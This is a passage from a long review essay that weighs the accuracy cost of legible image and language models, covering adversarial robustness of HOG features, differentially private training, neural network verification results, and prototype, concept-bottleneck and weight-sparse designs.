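*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested a very mild distribution shift. The researchers collected new test photographs for ImageNet and ran existing networks and a Fisher vector pipeline on them. Every model lost a lot of accuracy. The best network's top-1 accuracy fell from 83 percent to 72, and its top-5 error rose from about 4 percent to 10.

The pipeline was therefore not immune to the shift. But the study is a poor guide to the size of the gap, because the researchers' own version of the Fisher vector system had a top-5 accuracy 17 percent below the published figure.

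Earlier examples suggest that a system holds up in new conditions if its rules still apply there. Active Search correctly placed the pictures from the other escalator because camera geometry is the same on both, and PDM-Closed outperformed the purely learned planners in road work zones that were new to it. The hand-engineered pedestrian detectors had no such rules, and one missed far more people when it was trained on photographs from another collection.

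### Pixel changes chosen to deceive

Training lowers a network's error by shifting its weights slightly. An attacker can raise the error by shifting the pixels instead, after working out whether brightening or darkening each one pushes the network away from the right answer. The changes can be too small for people to notice. HOG sorts brightness changes into a few coarse bins and discards the rest, so we might hope it discards the attacker's changes too.

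Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They altered each pixel by up to 4 of its 255 brightness levels to fool one network, VGG-16, and gave the same images to AlexNet and to several classifiers that used HOG features. The table shows the results for the HOG settings that worked best.

| System | Original images | Altered images | Share of accuracy lost |
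|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90% | 77% | 14% |
| HOG, nearest neighbors | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| HOG, linear SVM | 50% | 36% | 27% |
| HOG, small network | 65% | 45% | 30% |
| HOG, SVM with curved boundaries | 86% | 60% | 31% |
| HOG, decision tree | 41% | 20% | 51% |

All the HOG classifiers lost a larger share of their accuracy than AlexNet did, and the decision tree, probably the easiest to read, lost the most.

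These figures are seriously flawed because Hsain and colleagues apparently measured accuracy on the photographs they had used for training. With simpler HOG settings, the SVM with curved boundaries scored 74 percent on its training photographs but only 33 percent on photographs it had not seen. It had evidently memorized many of its answers, which may be unusually easy for an attack to change. The linear SVM is a better guide because it scored about the same on both sets, 42 and 41 percent. The attack cut its accuracy to 27 percent, a relative loss of 35 percent, still more than twice AlexNet's.

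HOG's formula suggests why this happens. Each gradient is the difference between two pixels, so an attacker who can change every pixel by 4 levels can change a difference by 8. At a strong edge with a horizontal difference of 40, like the one in the earlier example cell, that turns the gradient's direction by at most 14 degrees. In a plain patch of sky where the horizontal difference is 5, the attacker can reduce it to 0 and create a vertical difference of 8, which turns the direction by 90 degrees. Normalization then amplifies the faint, altered gradient until it counts as much as a strong one.

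If this explanation is right, normalizing over larger groups of cells should help, because a strong edge nearby would keep the faint gradients small. In the experiment, the SVM with curved boundaries kept 69 percent of its accuracy with blocks of three by three cells, up from 42 percent with single cells.

Networks are still vulnerable to attack. The same attack cut VGG-16's own accuracy from 98 to about 18 percent, and a version that took ten smaller steps cut it to about 1 percent. AlexNet did much better only because the attack targeted a different network. Hsain and colleagues didn't attack the HOG classifiers directly, but they cite earlier work in which such attacks did substantial damage.

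They also cite one result in favor of hand-designed features. A system by Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw that combined HOG with SIFT told cats from dogs 81 percent of the time under strong attack, compared with 70 percent for a VGG network. But that system also processed images at several levels of abstraction, an unusual design that may explain its advantage. The evidence is too thin to say which kind of feature is more robust in general, so it gives us no reason to count robustness to attack as a benefit of designing features by hand.

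### Training that protects privacy

A trained network can reveal its training data. Attackers have managed to reconstruct photographs from the training set of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which would be a serious problem if the photographs were medical scans. Differential privacy limits this risk by limiting how much any one example can affect the result. Suppose A is a training procedure that involves some randomness, and D and D′ are training sets that differ in one example. A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

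Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving much stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, usually one in 100,000 in these experiments. Apart from that allowance, adding someone's photograph can make a given outcome at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, about 20 times when ε = 3, and about 3,000 times when ε = 8.

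The usual method changes ordinary training in two ways. At each step, the program computes how each photograph in a random batch would shift the weights, and shrinks any shift that exceeds a fixed size. It then averages the shifts and adds random noise, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular photograph was in the batch. Each step still reveals a little about the photographs, so a strong privacy guarantee requires either few steps or a lot of noise in each.

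This suits hand-designed features. A program can compute them from each photograph separately with a fixed formula, which uses up no privacy, and the classifier then starts from useful numbers instead of raw pixels. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, tried this with scattering features, the wavelet measurements described earlier. On CIFAR-10, the best private network at the time reached 66.2 percent accuracy at ε = 7.53. A classifier on scattering features reached the same accuracy at ε = 2.6, a guarantee more than 130 times stronger. Scattering features also did better on two easier datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

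The result surprised people because the scattering classifiers had more weights than the networks they beat, and noise should do more harm when there are more weights. Tramèr and Boneh found that private training behaves much like ordinary training with very small steps, and that classifiers on scattering features learn faster under those conditions. They also added up to 500,000 labeled photographs to CIFAR-10's 50,000, and estimated that a network would need about ten times as much private data to outperform the fixed features.

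Better training was enough. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) used a 40-layer network and much larger batches. They also rescaled the network's intermediate values and averaged each photograph's effect over several cropped and mirrored copies before limiting the size of that effect. At ε = 8, changes of this kind raised accuracy from 50.8 to 79.7 percent in their development tests. The table gives official CIFAR-10 accuracies, using the better of their two networks for each ε.

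| Privacy level | Scattering features | Network trained only on CIFAR-10 | Network pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 60.3% | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| ε = 2 | 67.2% | 65.9% | 95.4% |
| ε = 3 | 69.3% | 70.7% | – |
| ε = 4 | – | 73.5% | 96.1% |
| ε = 8 | – | 81.4% | 96.7% |
| No privacy | about 71% | above 95% | – |

Without privacy, the scattering classifier makes about six times as many mistakes as a network trained on the same photographs. If its accuracy stayed at 71 percent under a privacy guarantee of ε = 8, it would make about 1.6 times as many mistakes as the network. At ε = 1, a stronger guarantee, it makes only 0.9 times as many. Stronger guarantees limit what the network can learn from the data, so the knowledge that designers built into the fixed features becomes more useful.

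The last column shows how much this depends on having no other data. De and colleagues first trained a network on public ImageNet photographs without privacy, then trained it privately on CIFAR-10. At ε = 1, this network made 5.3 mistakes per hundred photographs and the scattering system made 39.7. Tramèr and Boneh had already seen the same effect using features learned from unlabeled ImageNet photographs, with 7.3 mistakes per hundred at ε = 2.

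Learned features have since outperformed scattering even without public photographs. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026), Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues still describe scattering as compelling at small values of ε. But they report that Tang and colleagues' method from *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) outperformed both scattering and De and colleagues' networks trained from scratch. This method first trains a network on images generated by random processes, which contain nobody's data, and then privately fits a simple classifier to the network's features. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) had also found learned features more effective than scattering under differential privacy.

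Hand-designed features might be useful for medical images, which look less like the public photographs that networks usually learn from. Mokhtari and colleagues propose chest X-rays and retinal photographs as standard tests, mainly because privacy matters so much in medicine. But even where scattering performs better, the resulting model is hard to follow. On CIFAR-10, scattering represents each tiny photograph with 15,552 numbers, so a linear classifier for ten categories has about 156,000 weights.

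### Proving things about code and networks

People can sometimes prove a property of readable code in a couple of lines. The driving planner's car-following formula sets the car's acceleration to a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²], where a is the acceleration limit and s is the distance to the car in front. Neither subtracted term can be negative, so the acceleration never exceeds a. If s is smaller than the safety margin s*, then (s*/s)² is greater than 1 and the acceleration is negative. The formula therefore always slows the car when it is too close, even at speeds and distances that nobody has tested. Someone could similarly prove that Flint's few lines of Python sort lists of any length. The driving proof doesn't rule out a crash, because the road may be icy or the sensors may report the wrong distance.

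Verifying a network takes more work. Suppose a tiny network takes two inputs p and q between 0 and 1, computes h = max(0, p − q) and outputs h − p. We want to prove that the output is never above 0. A verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, first works with ranges. Both h and p lie between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 1, which doesn't settle the question. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases:

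- if p ≥ q, then h = p − q and the output is −q, which is at most 0;
- if p < q, then h = 0 and the output is −p, which is also at most 0.

This proves the property for every input. But each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, and even a small benchmark network for aircraft collision avoidance has 300. The best verifiers avoid most of the splitting by calculating tighter ranges.

An annual competition measures what neural network verifiers can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of traditionally designed systems as a successful field and the verification of neural networks as an open problem. The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. A verifier settles a question by proving the property or finding an input that violates it.

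| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | keeps a simulated drone stable | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | stays close to a simple formula | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same label if pixels change by one brightness level | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | same label if pixels change by 1 to 15 levels | 0 | 36 | 45 |
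| Classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | same label after small pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | same label after changes to between one and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but its questions concern small changes to particular photographs, sometimes to a single pixel. The transformers are tiny, but their calculations are harder to bound. Some sets leave out questions that a simple method could answer, which makes the verifiers look weaker than they are.

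The properties of the two controllers come closest to what people can prove about code, because they cover whole ranges of situations. Checking such properties is feasible here because the controllers have only six and four inputs. The taxiing result is especially relevant to legibility because, in 59 of the 60 cases, the verifier proved that the opaque controller's output stays within a stated margin of a formula that people can read. In the other case, it found an input for which the output falls outside the margin. In Flint's terms, each of the 59 proofs comes close to showing that a helpful story about the network is accurate over a range of inputs.

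For photographs, the proofs are much narrower. A typical proof shows that a network will keep labeling one particular picture correctly as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. It doesn't cover other pictures, even of the same object from another angle. Two of the three traffic sign networks were right about 95 to 96 percent of the time on ordinary German signs. Yet in 36 of the 45 cases, α,β-CROWN found a small change that fooled the network being tested, and it couldn't prove any of the other nine safe.

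Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained for provable stability on CIFAR-10. When the proofs had to cover changes of up to 2 brightness levels, the more accurate of two networks labeled 85.4 percent of photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label would hold for only 60.3 percent. When they had to cover changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy was about 57 percent and the provable share about 35 percent. An ordinary network labels about 96 percent correctly. The 85.4 percent is barely above the 84.7 percent that Oyallon and colleagues list for scattering with a small trained classifier, so requiring provable stability removes most of the learned network's lead in accuracy. This doesn't show that the gap closes, because those scattering systems came with no proof of stability and might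 lose as much accuracy if their designers had to provide one.

### Nobody can specify a pedestrian

A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, such as "the output list is in order and contains the same numbers as the input" or "the acceleration is negative when the gap is below the margin". But nobody has an exact statement of which grids of pixels show a pedestrian. Such a statement would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, though perhaps a slow one. So nobody can prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, whether it is a network or a hand-written program. Even if people read every line of a HOG detector and verified that it computes its gradients correctly, it might still detect a car in an image of the sea.

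One workaround is to use another network in place of the missing definition. In one of the competition's sets, a trained generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every scene the generator can draw within certain limits. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of these 21 questions, proving 8 and refuting 12. Another set similarly uses a generator to slant handwritten digits, and the best verifiers settled all 72 questions. These proofs cover more realistic changes than a shift of a few brightness levels, but they apply to real roads and handwriting only to the extent that the generated images resemble them.

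People also have to trust the verifier. Eight of the thirteen programs in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the valid counterexample needed to support it. One program gave 955 such answers, and the winner gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but it gave ten such answers elsewhere, and the transformer set contains few known counterexamples that would expose a false proof. Vibecheck, whose developers had AI write the code, came second with no recorded errors. Ladner and colleagues hope verifiers will eventually have to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

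Readable code therefore has an advantage in the parts of a system that people can specify, such as planning rules, geometry and checks on a network's output. In recognition, people can read more of a hand-engineered pipeline than of a network, but they can't prove what they most want to know about it.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Without a proof, the next best thing is a system that almost never fails on easy cases. The best current models still fall short of that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to answer every variant correctly on repeated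 tries. The top score on this stricter measure was 92.4 percent, which means at least one mistake in about one group in thirteen. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes that score to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped the models much less there than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in current models on 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy.

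The failure rates would be lower on a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. No hand-engineered system can answer questions like these, so we have no legible system whose reliability we could compare. A hand-written program usually gives the same answer to the same picture, so it would also repeat its mistakes. A slightly different photograph could still change its answer, as the altered CIFAR-10 images did.

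## What does legibility cost when the network is still trained?

A network under a legibility constraint still learns its own features. In recent tests on photographs, such constraints reduced accuracy by zero to a few percentage points, but they made only the last steps of the decision readable. When the constraint covers a whole language model, the model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of the same capability.

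### Many models that fit equally well

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument that legibility need not reduce performance. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and writes that in years of work on medicine, criminal justice, energy and credit she has not found a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model.

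One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. A search procedure called CORELS produced a one-sentence rule that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison alone doesn't show that readable models match opaque ones learned from data. But Rudin reports that standard machine learning methods did no better on this problem either. Opaque models also did no better than a readable one in a 2018 credit-scoring contest, where the organizers had asked for opaque models with explanations attached.

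Rudin's explanation is that a limited amount of data rarely singles out one best model. She calls the models with close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. Suppose that in a test on 1,000 people, a complicated model is right about 680 and a short list of rules is right about 670. Chance alone could easily move the first number by 15, so the test doesn't establish which is more accurate.

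Finding the readable model can be hard. CORELS looks for the list of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ · (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth including. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without testing them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

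A readable model can also be more accurate, because reading it helps people notice problems in the data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models helped the team correct errors and false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did. The most accurate models they found were readable.

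Later work on tables of named variables mostly supports her. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off. Its own study compared sixteen readable methods only with one another, on 216 real-world tables, so it doesn't measure the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models. It did find that methods that search for the simplest possible model took much longer to train. On yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, so someone who wants the most accurate readable model may have to try several.

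The argument is much weaker for photographs. A reader can understand a short rule about age and prior arrests, but a short rule about a few pixels can't recognize a chair, and Rudin agrees that this kind of simplicity makes no sense for pixels. The Rashomon set for photographs may still be enormous, since training the same network from different random starting points gives different weights. But the size of the set doesn't help if all its members are large networks.

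Simple and complicated models are also less likely to tie at recognizing images than at predicting rearrests. Nobody can predict rearrests very well, so both kinds of model soon reach the same limit. People can name the objects in most photographs, so a better model has plenty of room to outperform a worse one. ImageNet's test set of 100,000 photographs was large enough to distinguish systems whose error rates differed by less than a percentage point, and the best pipeline of 2012 had an error rate almost ten points higher than AlexNet's.

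Rudin proposes a vision network that people can partly follow. She thinks each field has to define interpretability for itself. For images, she starts from how experts explain their judgments to one another, by pointing at parts of the picture.

### Networks that point to parts

A prototype network imitates this. In the version Rudin describes, by Chen, Li and colleagues, training picks out pieces of the training photographs to serve as prototypes, such as the head or the throat of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, the network looks for places that resemble each prototype and computes

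score for a species = Σ wⱼ · (similarity to prototype j)

where training sets the weights w. A reader can see which part of the bird matched which prototype, and how much each match added. This is a lot like the deformable part model, with learned features instead of HOG and no penalty for parts in unusual places.

Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they came from. A newer comparison in *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) is less favorable to the early designs. It covers five datasets that require telling apart similar kinds of bird, car, pet, dog and flower. The table shows accuracy in percent for an ordinary network (ConvNeXt-Tiny) and four of the prototype networks.

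| System | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 | – |
| ProtoPNet, 2019 | 79.2 | 86.1 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 92.1 | −5.6 |
| PIP-Net, 2023 | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 | 80.8 | 91.8 | −1.4 |
| LucidPPN, 2025 | 81.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 79.5 | 95.0 | −0.8 |
| OPAL, 2026 | 85.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 96.1 | +1.6 |

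Most earlier networks learned their features and prototypes at the same time, so the prototypes had to be adjusted as the features changed, and several prototypes could end up matching the same thing. OPAL fixes the prototypes before training. It gives each class five slots in a list of numbers, or 1,000 slots for 200 bird species. At every location in the photograph, the slots receive shares that add up to 1, so one location can't strongly support two slots. The program keeps each slot's highest share, rescales the list to length 1, and chooses the class whose slots match best.

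For example, suppose there are only two species with two slots each, and the highest shares are 0.8 and 0.6 for the sparrow and 0.1 and 0.1 for the finch. Rescaling gives 0.79, 0.59, 0.10 and 0.10. The fixed target for the sparrow is 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0, so the sparrow's match is 0.79 × 0.71 + 0.59 × 0.71 = 0.98, while the finch's is 0.14. If the network had found only one of the sparrow's parts, the match would be at most 0.71, so the design rewards finding several parts of the bird.

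Carretero and colleagues added OPAL to nine networks and tested each on all five collections. In 39 of the 45 cases, the OPAL version matched or beat the ordinary version of the same network. The average gain was 2.9 points and the largest loss was 1.0.

Some of that gain probably comes from poorly trained ordinary networks. The biggest improvements, of 10 to 12 points, were mostly for older networks on the car photographs, where the ordinary versions scored only 72 to 74 percent. The largest ConvNeXt network also did worse on cars than the smallest one, at 82.1 percent against 87.8, which suggests that the shared training procedure didn't suit the ordinary networks. A harder test compares the best ordinary network on each collection with the best OPAL network. OPAL still scores 1.3 to 3.6 points higher on four of the five collections, and 0.6 points lower on flowers.

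Another of their experiments separates the legible part of the design from the rest. A version with the fixed targets, but without the competition or the single best location for each slot, averaged 90.1 percent across the collections. Full OPAL averaged 90.3 and the ordinary network 88.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from the fixed targets, which an opaque network could use just as well. Tying each score to a place in the photograph made little difference, so this kind of legibility didn't reduce performance on these tests.

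This design lost no accuracy partly because it restricts the network so little. A deep network still computes the features, and nobody can say why it scores one patch as a good match for an ear. The highlighted patch may not contain all the evidence, because each location in a deep network's last layer can draw on much of the photograph. BagNets, which confine each feature to a small square, made about twice as many errors as the best ordinary network in that comparison.

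Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker alternative would require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. In vision, the effect of either rule would depend on whether a prototype network counts as interpretable. If it does, accuracy would barely fall, but most of the computation would remain as opaque as before.

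### Networks that name concepts

A concept bottleneck uses words instead of patches. It splits the decision into two steps:

label = f(g(x))

Here g is a network that scores the image x on a list of named concepts, such as "red crest" or "webbed feet". The function f combines the scores into a label, usually with a weighted sum. If g scores a cardinal high on "webbed feet", a person can correct the score and see whether the label changes.

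The first concept bottlenecks needed people to mark the concepts in the training photographs. Newer ones usually have a language model suggest the concepts and use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to score them. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers v and a phrase into a list t of the same length, and the concept's score is

s = v · t = v₁t₁ + v₂t₂ + …

which is high when the phrase fits the picture.

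In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) argue that a single score per concept is too crude, because a concept can matter differently for different classes. In their conditional version, the phrase also names the class, so "red crest" gets one score for cardinals and another for woodpeckers. On average over six collections, the system was about 3.5 points less accurate than a linear probe, which applies a weighted sum to CLIP's numbers without using concepts. It was about 2.4 points less accurate than another opaque method, which learns the best wording for CLIP's prompts.

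Part of that loss comes from requiring each concept to be true of the class it supports. A language model checks every pair of concept and class, and the program removes any positive score for a concept that could never apply, such as webbed feet for a cardinal. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of omitting this check.

| Collection | Accuracy with check | Accuracy without | Interpretability with check | Interpretability without |
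|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.6% | 77.0% | 79.3% | 39.6% |
| Flowers | 89.5% | 89.6% | 82.4% | 35.6% |
| Pets | 89.6% | 89.9% | 68.9% | 39.5% |

The fact-checking lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.3 points and roughly doubled the interpretability score. But a language model produced that score by answering multiple-choice questions about whether the concepts behind a prediction were true of the class and distinguished it from similar classes. A closely related model had done the fact-checking, so the score may partly measure how well the two models agree. The study didn't test whether people would find the explanations twice as good.

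### Why random words work

Jiang and colleagues also built a bottleneck from 512 random words, and it still classified images accurately. Random words can work because their scores can preserve the information in CLIP's representation of an image. Suppose CLIP represented each picture and each word with only two numbers, with (3, 1) for one picture, (1, 1) for "tax" and (1, −1) for "piano". The picture's scores would be 3 + 1 = 4 for "tax" and 3 − 1 = 2 for "piano". Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1, so the classifier can recover both of the picture's original numbers.

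The version of CLIP in these experiments represents each input as 512 numbers, and with 512 sufficiently different words, a classifier can recover all of them. The bottleneck then removes no information, and what the words mean doesn't affect the decision. Wentworth imagined replacing a model's labels with random strings. Researchers did this here and still got accurate results.

The general problem is leakage, where concept scores carry information about the label that the concepts' names don't suggest. A shorter list of concepts leaves less room for it. Earlier systems used anywhere from 32 to 10,000 concepts for the same 200 species of bird, and a list of 10,000 could easily pass on everything CLIP had computed. The conditional version may also leak through the class name in each phrase. The score for "cardinal, red crest" could be high simply because the bird looks like a cardinal. Jiang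 and colleagues use the same learned prompt for every class and concept to prevent leakage, but this doesn't rule out leakage through the class name.

A concept score can also fail to track the plain meaning of its name. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, made a series of copies of a handwritten digit, each redder than the last, and tested whether three networks that link images with text could order them by redness. All three, including CLIP, made many mistakes, and two could change their answer when the same two pictures swapped places. One of these two, Moondream2, did contain the right information. The researchers recovered the order perfectly by using the network's own features to match each picture to the most similar item in a graded series of red examples. So examples can sometimes define a concept better than a word can, but somebody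 has to check each concept.

### Are more capable networks harder to read?

Both designs rest on a large trained network, so their legibility depends partly on how easy that network's features are to understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared six vision transformers. Two were ordinary classifiers trained on labeled photographs, and four were newer general-purpose networks: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

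The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split each network's activity into features. They recruited about 440 people and analyzed the answers of the 377 who passed their checks. For each feature, participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated it, with the relevant areas highlighted, and an artificial picture made to activate it as much as possible. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture, and others described the feature in words.

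On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger of the two ordinary classifiers scored 86, CLIP and DINOv3 about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. For all four of these newer networks, people's descriptions also fitted the features less well and agreed with one another less than for the ordinary classifier of the same size. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on any of three tasks, and they conclude that the two are largely independent, although the newer networks' lower scores here and their lead on ImageNet suggest a trade-off.

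Six networks are too few to support that conclusion, because a correlation in a sample that small has to be stronger than about 0.8 to count as significant. Seven of the nine reported correlations were negative, meaning better networks had less understandable features, and the strongest was −0.77. The data are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong trade-off.

DINOv3 is better evidence that a network can be both capable and legible. It is one of the most capable of the six, yet people located its features much more accurately than those of its predecessor. Its training encourages features that respond to small areas, and networks with such features were much easier for people to understand (a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking scores). Developers might therefore be able to make features clearer by changing the training objective, though nobody has tested whether this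 would lower performance.

The researchers extracted the features after training (post-hoc interpretation) from networks that had no legibility constraint, so the study doesn't measure how much capability such a constraint removes. Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features even though that model had the lowest score on the clicking task, which is a good reason not to rely on impressions of legibility.

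### Setting most weights to zero

Weight-sparse transformers apply the constraint to the whole network. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained theirs on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest-magnitude weights in each part of the network to zero. They keep all the weights at first, then gradually reduce the number over the first half of training. Each neuron ends up with only a few connections, which makes it hard for the network to spread one concept across many neurons or to use one neuron for many concepts.

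The team measured capability by the network's average loss when predicting the next piece of code, where lower is better. To measure legibility, they wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. For each task, a program searches for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons and other small parts that can do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The legibility score is the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks. Among networks with the same loss, the sparse one had circuits about 16 times smaller. These circuits also seem to be how the network actually does the tasks, because removing just those few parts from the full network severely damaged its performance.

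In a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. Developers can therefore recover the lost capability by building a larger network, but this takes more computing power.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary networks of similar capability. A developer whose computing power grew fourfold every year would take about three to five years to make up that difference. Better methods could reduce the factor somewhat, since many neurons go dead during training and the software doesn't take full advantage of the zero weights. But the team thinks such networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones or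 match the capability of the leading models.

Even an unlimited budget might not be enough at present, because the team has had trouble keeping networks legible beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. The estimated lag of three to five years therefore depends on the method working at sizes where it hasn't worked yet.

The bracket task shows what people gain from making the network legible. By tracing the circuit, the researchers found that the network detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. The average should fall as the text gets longer, because two opening brackets make up a fifth of a text with ten pieces but only a fiftieth of one with a hundred. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They could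 also make it add a bracket by putting unmatched ones in a comment before the list. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar capability.

This is the kind of knowledge Flint wanted. It covers inputs nobody had tried, so testing alone might not have provided it. But the circuit was small, and the researchers knew what task to look for. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team thinks the circuit would have been hard to trace without examples of the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* notes the further difficulty that one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

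Commenting on Gao and colleagues' announcement on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which must involve far more than a few neurons. The team, which calls the project "a very ambitious bet," accepts that the circuits for complex behavior would be extremely large and that people might need AI to make sense of them.

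They also suggest using sparse networks to help interpret ordinary ones. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two, called bridges. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to close a string with the other type. A sparse network built only to study deception, for instance, would need much less computing power than one that did everything. But the system in use would still be the ordinary network, and people would be interpreting it after training.

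### A theory that promises no loss

Barbiero and colleagues claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is only "an artefact of model design", and that their language models match opaque ones. Whether this is right depends on what they count as interpretable. They set three conditions:

- the network uses each concept the way the reader does, so that making a picture redder raises its score for "red";
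- the output depends only on the concepts, so that nothing else can change it while they stay the same;
- the network combines the concepts in a way that is simple enough for the reader to follow.

Weight-sparse transformers fail all three by this standard, because sparsity limits how a network computes without determining what its parts mean. Gao and colleagues count small circuits as legible, whatever their parts stand for. The claim of no loss and the estimate of 100 to 1,000 times the computing power therefore concern different kinds of legibility and don't contradict each other.

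Barbiero and colleagues accept that the conditions limit what a network can do. If a list of concepts leaves out something useful about the input, no way of combining the concepts can bring it back. Their solution is to add a second, unrestricted part called a residual:

output = F(concepts) + r(input)

Here F is the readable part, and r is a residual that can use anything in the input. The residual doesn't affect how F trains, so it can't take over F's role. It then learns to correct F's errors.

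The researchers tested this on small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. With concepts alone, perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of this gap but not all of it, so the result falls short of the claim that the models match. When they switched off the residual in their best model, perplexity rose back to about the level of the model with concepts alone.

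The complete model combines a weak legible model with a strong opaque one, the residual, that corrects its mistakes. It doesn't meet the second condition, because the residual can change the output while every concept stays the same. The legible part meets the condition, but it predicts more than ten times worse.

That can still be useful, because people can read exactly what the concepts contribute. Turning on a group of related concepts more than doubled the probability of the corresponding words. In the best model, changing a concept had about two thirds of the effect it had in the model with concepts alone, compared with a third when the residual was trained without restrictions. But anyone who wanted to be sure that the model would never do a certain thing would also have to understand the residual, which nobody has made legible.

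The third condition also reduces capability. Steerling-8B, the largest language model built around concepts, has about 33,000 named concepts and another 101,000 that it learned without names. Barbiero and colleagues looked only at the named concepts and found that about 500 accounted for nearly all of the group's influence on the model's predictions, which is still too many for a person to inspect. When they allowed only the 16 most active concepts, few enough for a person to read through, the predictions got worse.

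## Can AI programmers write legible systems that close the gap?

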